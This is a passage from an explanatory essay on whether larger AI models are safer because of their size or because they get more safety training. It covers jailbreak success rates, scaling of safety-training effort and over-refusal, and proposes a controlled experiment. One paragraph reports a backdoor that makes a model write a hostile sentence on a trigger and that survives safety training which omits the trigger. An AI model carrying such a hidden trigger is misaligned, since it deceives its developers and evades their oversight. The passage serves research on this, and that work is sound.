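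The team then used adversarial training, which teaches a model to give the right answer despite an attack. Each round added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but they used more computation overall because each round required more. Large models that were more robust at the start stayed ahead, but their lead did not grow.

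Larger models also resisted the attack better when the attacker moved the string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through. No model resisted it well when the string came at the beginning. However, training against a weak attack gave small models more protection against a strong one than it gave large models.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used Howe and colleagues' data to estimate how the effort needed to reach a safety target changes with size. If N is the number of parameters, the effort is

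B = aN^α,

where *a* is a constant and α shows how fast effort grows. For spam classifiers and a target attack success rate of 10%, α was 0.60 for compute and −0.42 for examples. A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times the compute (10^0.60) but only 38% as many examples (10^−0.42). These figures may flatter the larger models, because the small ones trained for more rounds against attacks that strengthened more slowly.

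In a new experiment, Canale also trained seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all with the same method. The models answered questions with two options, and training continued until they chose the unwanted one rarely enough.

| Unwanted behaviour | Rate before training, smallest to largest model | Examples a model ten times larger would need |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 61% to 96% | about 78% as many |
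| Choosing a false answer | 53% to 12% | about 9% as many |
| Stating risky preferences, such as seeking power | between 37% and 48%, no clear trend | about 30% as many |

The first row is too uncertain to show whether larger models need fewer examples. The figure for false answers is misleading because the large models started close to the target. When Canale changed the target to halving each model's own starting rate, a model ten times larger needed about 37% as many examples. Most of the remaining advantage comes from the smaller end of the range. The 0.5-billion-parameter model reached the target in only one of its six runs on false answers and risky preferences, because the training damaged its general knowledge.

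A hidden behaviour was much harder to remove. Canale planted a backdoor that made a model write a hostile sentence whenever a trigger appeared. Training that included the trigger removed the backdoor within 256 examples at every model size. When the training left out the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. A developer could therefore put a lot of work into safety training and still leave in place a fault that nobody had found.

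Canale's work is a single-author preprint, and its main experiment doesn't test refusals because Canale dropped the jailbreak category before registering the study. Other recent experiments do test refusals, and their results depend heavily on the attack. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) trained three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama on the same data. Attack strings found by automated search succeeded 38% to 48% of the time against the small models and 12% against the large one. Another attack, ActorBreaker, succeeded 43% to 47% of the time against the small models and 42% against the large one, so a study using only that attack would have found almost no advantage for size.

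*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tests a safety stage between pre-training and post-training. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters went through this stage and then through fine-tuning with no safety examples. Their average attack success rates were 11.2%, 7.6% and 5.1%, respectively. Larger models had lower rates, but the models generated their own training material, so the larger ones may have produced better material.

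Differences between model families can be bigger than either of these gaps. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) compares four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The bigger models started out significantly safer, but the benefit of further preference training depended mostly on the family. After training on 1,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers found nothing in either developer's reports to explain the difference.

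### Different training at one size

Experiments at a single model size give strong evidence that safety training works, and show that its benefits level off quickly. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports harmfulness scores (lower is better) for four chat models after training on different numbers of safety examples.

| Safety examples | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
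| 100 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| 2,500 | 1.5 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 8.7 |

The two Llama models did best with 1,000 examples and the two Qwen models with 500. With more examples the scores got worse, slightly for Llama and more clearly for Qwen. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), improvement levelled off at around 1,000 examples. A Llama 3.1 model gave unsafe replies 2.75% of the time after 600 examples, 1.00% after 1,000 and 0.70% after 1,800. Over-refusal hardly changed, rising from 11.4% to 12.2%.

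A plateau like this could be one reason the cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic score so close to their flagships on ordinary harmful requests.

Extra safety training may still have a benefit that a refusal test misses. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) varied the share of safety examples in the training data of two 7-billion-parameter models. A larger share made the models safer immediately, but it did even more to preserve their safety through later fine-tuning on other data. It also made them gradually less useful. Two models with the same refusal score could therefore differ in how well their refusals last through further training.

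The type of training can matter far more than the amount, as the equal-size comparisons of DeepSeek's distilled models suggested. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a study of 121 models by largely the same team as *SSP-Bench*, compared two ways of distilling reasoning into the same base models. DeepSeek's method cut one base model's score for coping with misleading changes of wording from 56.9 to 2.6 out of 100. The other method lowered the score moderately for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and raised it for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen. This score measures errors in tasks such as judging the tone of a text, so it doesn't show that the models became more willing to help with harmful requests.

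### The assumption that a family shares its training

Researchers often treat models from one family as if they differed only in size, which seems reasonable because the models share a developer and usually much of the same data. Deniz and colleagues make this assumption explicitly for Qwen3, Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. Among the Qwen3.5 models, they found that the overall score rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, then by only about 3 points up to 27 billion. They conclude that a model needs a minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour, and that beyond that size the developer's training matters more.

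The overall score is a poor measure of that, because it also includes factual accuracy and code security. On the parts closest to this subject, size made almost no difference among the larger Qwen3.5 models. Between 9 and 122 billion parameters, their jailbreak scores are between 98.7 and 99.5, and their safety alignment scores are between 85.4 and 86.6.

Qwen3's flagship and smaller models were post-trained differently. The flagships went through a four-stage process, while the smaller models were distilled, which took a tenth of the GPU hours according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. That figure covers all post-training, so it doesn't show that the smaller models got a tenth of the safety training. But a safety gap between a flagship and a smaller model could come from the training method as easily as from size.

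*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to become comparably safe. It was also harder to make the smaller model safe without making it refuse harmless requests. Meta may therefore have given the small model the larger share of safety data, contrary to the argument that small models get less safety training. If Meta used the same mix for both, the small model would probably have come out less safe despite equal treatment.

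Howe and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using harmful requests that each model had refused before the attack. The attack worked less often on larger models. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each example of safety training. That explanation fits their classifier experiments, but Alibaba did the safety training on these chat models and may have given the larger ones more of it, which could also explain the result.

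Researchers can isolate the effect of size within a model family only if they have the developer's training recipe for each model or do the safety training themselves, starting from base models.

### When size changes the effect of training

Larger models might learn more from each example, in which case flagships would look safer even if developers gave every tier the same safety training. This is the strongest objection to explaining the link between capability and safety by uneven effort, because effort and capability may not be separate causes.

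The straight-line model of safety needs one more term to allow for this:

S = a + bC + gE + mCE.

S is still the safety score, C is capability and E is training effort. The new interaction term, *mCE*, makes the effect of effort depend on capability, and vice versa. One more unit of effort now adds *g* + *mC* points to the safety score, and one more point of capability adds *b* + *mE*. If *m* is positive, more capable models gain more from extra effort, and capability helps more when there has been more training.

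Suppose that a = 60, b = 0, g = 4 and m = 0.05. A small model with a capability of 20 gains 5 points from each unit of effort, and a flagship with a capability of 80 gains 8. Without training, both score 60. If the developer gives the small model 1 unit and the flagship 4, they score 65 and 92, a gap of 27 points.

The share of that gap due to uneven effort depends on which model's effort changes. Raising the small model's effort to 4 would lift its score to 80 and close 15 points of the gap, while cutting the flagship's effort to 1 would lower its score to 68 and close 24 points. The two amounts differ because model size and training effort interact. A claim such as "half of the gap comes from training" therefore has no clear meaning unless the writer specifies which model's training would change.

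Several results suggest that safety training helps larger models more. Ganguli and colleagues found that safety improved with size only among models trained with RLHF, and Meta's small model needed proportionally more safety data. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which covers models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, ordinary post-training taught the larger models much more about telling safe from unsafe content. China Unicom's repair of the R1 family also helped the flagship most.

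How strongly safety training and model size interact seems to depend on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a staged version, and the staged version's advantage grew across three sizes of Qwen3. The model's family mattered too. In a larger test, the staged version lowered the rate of harmful replies by 35.3 points for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 but by only 6.6 points for a Llama of the same size.

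Whether safety training and model size appear to interact can depend on the units. Suppose training cuts a small model's attack success rate from 40% to 20% and a large model's from 10% to 5%. The small model's drop is four times as large in percentage points, but both rates halved, so there is no interaction in proportional terms. Howe and colleagues found that large models kept their lead without extending it, which is roughly this kind of proportional benefit.

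The objection is probably right in part, at least for models with up to a few billion parameters, where the evidence is best. It means that a safety gap between tiers can appear even when developers put equal effort into training each one. But it gives little support to the idea that capable models become safe by themselves, because an interaction between model size and safety training has no effect without the training.

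### What "equal effort" means

Researchers who equalise training effort across models have to specify how they measure effort, because the choice can change which model looks better. By Canale's figures for spam classifiers, if a small model needs 1,000 examples to reach the safety target, a model ten times larger would need about 380. If both get 500 examples, only the large model reaches the target. But if both get the compute needed to train the small model on 1,000 examples, the large model can train on only 100 and misses the target, while the small one reaches it.

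Giving two models **equal examples** comes closest to the everyday idea of treating them alike, since a developer can use one safety dataset for a whole family. But equal counts are informative only if the quality of the examples and the training method are also the same. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) got excellent results with about 13,000 carefully chosen safety examples, where a less selective approach had needed at least 60,000. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Qwen3 8B gave harmful replies 24.4% of the time after staged training on half of the data and 58.5% of the time after standard training on all of it.

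**Equal compute** puts large models at a disadvantage, as in the example above. Compute is also hard to separate from data. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained one model on sets of 100 to 63,094 pairs of replies. Under its fixed training schedules, larger sets generally meant more training steps, so a gain from them could have come from the new examples or from the longer training.

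**Equal staff hours** would include work that the other measures leave out, such as writing policies, finding jailbreaks and checking results. None of these experiments measures staff hours, which are also hard to divide between models. If a red-teamer spends a week finding a jailbreak in the flagship and the company uses the fix in all three tiers, the company could assign the whole week to the flagship or split it three ways.

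Canale measures **effort until a target score**, which shows developers what it would take to make a small model as safe as a flagship. But this measure favors models that start close to the target, as happened with false answers, and a model that never reaches the target has no finite score. Canale's figures also leave out the effort of finding the failures. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, evaluation alone took 45% to 71% of the GPU time.

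The best starting point for testing the argument about uneven safety training is to train every model on the same safety examples, which shows whether a gap between tiers would remain. Researchers should also report the compute used and how much training each model needs to reach a target level of safety, because a small model that needs three times as many examples as a large one could still take less compute to train.

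### A study that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would test every model size with every amount of safety training. Canale's protocol recommends at least five sizes spanning a factor of 100, all starting as base models. The seven Qwen2.5 models meet that standard, although they also differ in architecture and pre-training. Separate copies of each model could be trained on 0, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 safety examples. Most of the amounts should be small because the gains in the earlier experiments levelled off at around 1,000 examples.

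Every run would use the same helpfulness data. Meta did this for *Llama 2* (2023), varying the safety data from none to about 100,000 samples while keeping about 900,000 helpfulness samples unchanged. To keep the number of training steps equal, researchers could replace the missing safety examples with ordinary requests. Training seven model sizes on six amounts of safety data, three times each, would take 126 runs. Canale's main experiment had 67 runs and took only 68 GPU hours, because it trained a small set of added weights instead of whole models. The new study would need more GPU time, since the models would have to write full replies, but a university laboratory could probably afford it.

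The tests should include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks unlike those in the training data, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Graders should record both whether a reply is harmful and whether it is a refusal, because the two measures can disagree. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that after researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama on ordinary instructions, its replies became less harmful even though it complied with more of the harmful requests. The two measures agreed better for larger models, possibly because small models write less coherent replies. A general knowledge test would show whether safety training had damaged the model's abilities.

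Each explanation predicts a different pattern. The table shows the flagship's lead over the small model in safety points, assuming capabilities of 80 for the flagship and 20 for the small model and a starting score of 60. In the last column, the flagship gets 4 units of effort and the small model gets 1.

| Explanation | Formula | No safety training | 2 units each | 4 units each | Uneven effort |
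|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only effort matters | 60 + 8E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Only capability matters | 60 + 0.2C | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Both matter separately | 60 + 0.1C + 6E | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Capable models learn more from training | 60 + 4E + 0.05CE | 0 | 6 | 12 | 27 |
| Capability is harmful, but effort hides it | 60 − 0.1C + 8E | −6 | −6 | −6 | 18 |

The last column resembles what outsiders see when they compare finished products. The flagship leads there under every explanation, so that column can't show which one is right, but the three equal-effort columns can. In those columns, no lead at any dose points to effort, a constant lead points to capability, and a lead that grows with the dose points to an interaction. Real results would be less tidy, especially once scores approach 100 and the gaps shrink. The jailbreaks therefore need to be hard enough that even the largest model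 with the most training still fails some of them.

The study would also need a condition in which larger models deliberately get more safety data. If that condition reproduced the gap between real model tiers, and equal amounts of safety data removed it, uneven training would be a convincing explanation. The results still wouldn't prove that any company trains its models unevenly.

For commercial models, only the developers can run the equivalent test. OpenAI, for example, could train GPT-6 Luna on the same safety examples as Astra, in the same amounts, and repeat its jailbreak tests. If Luna still trailed Astra by as much, a difference in the amount of safety training could not explain the gap.
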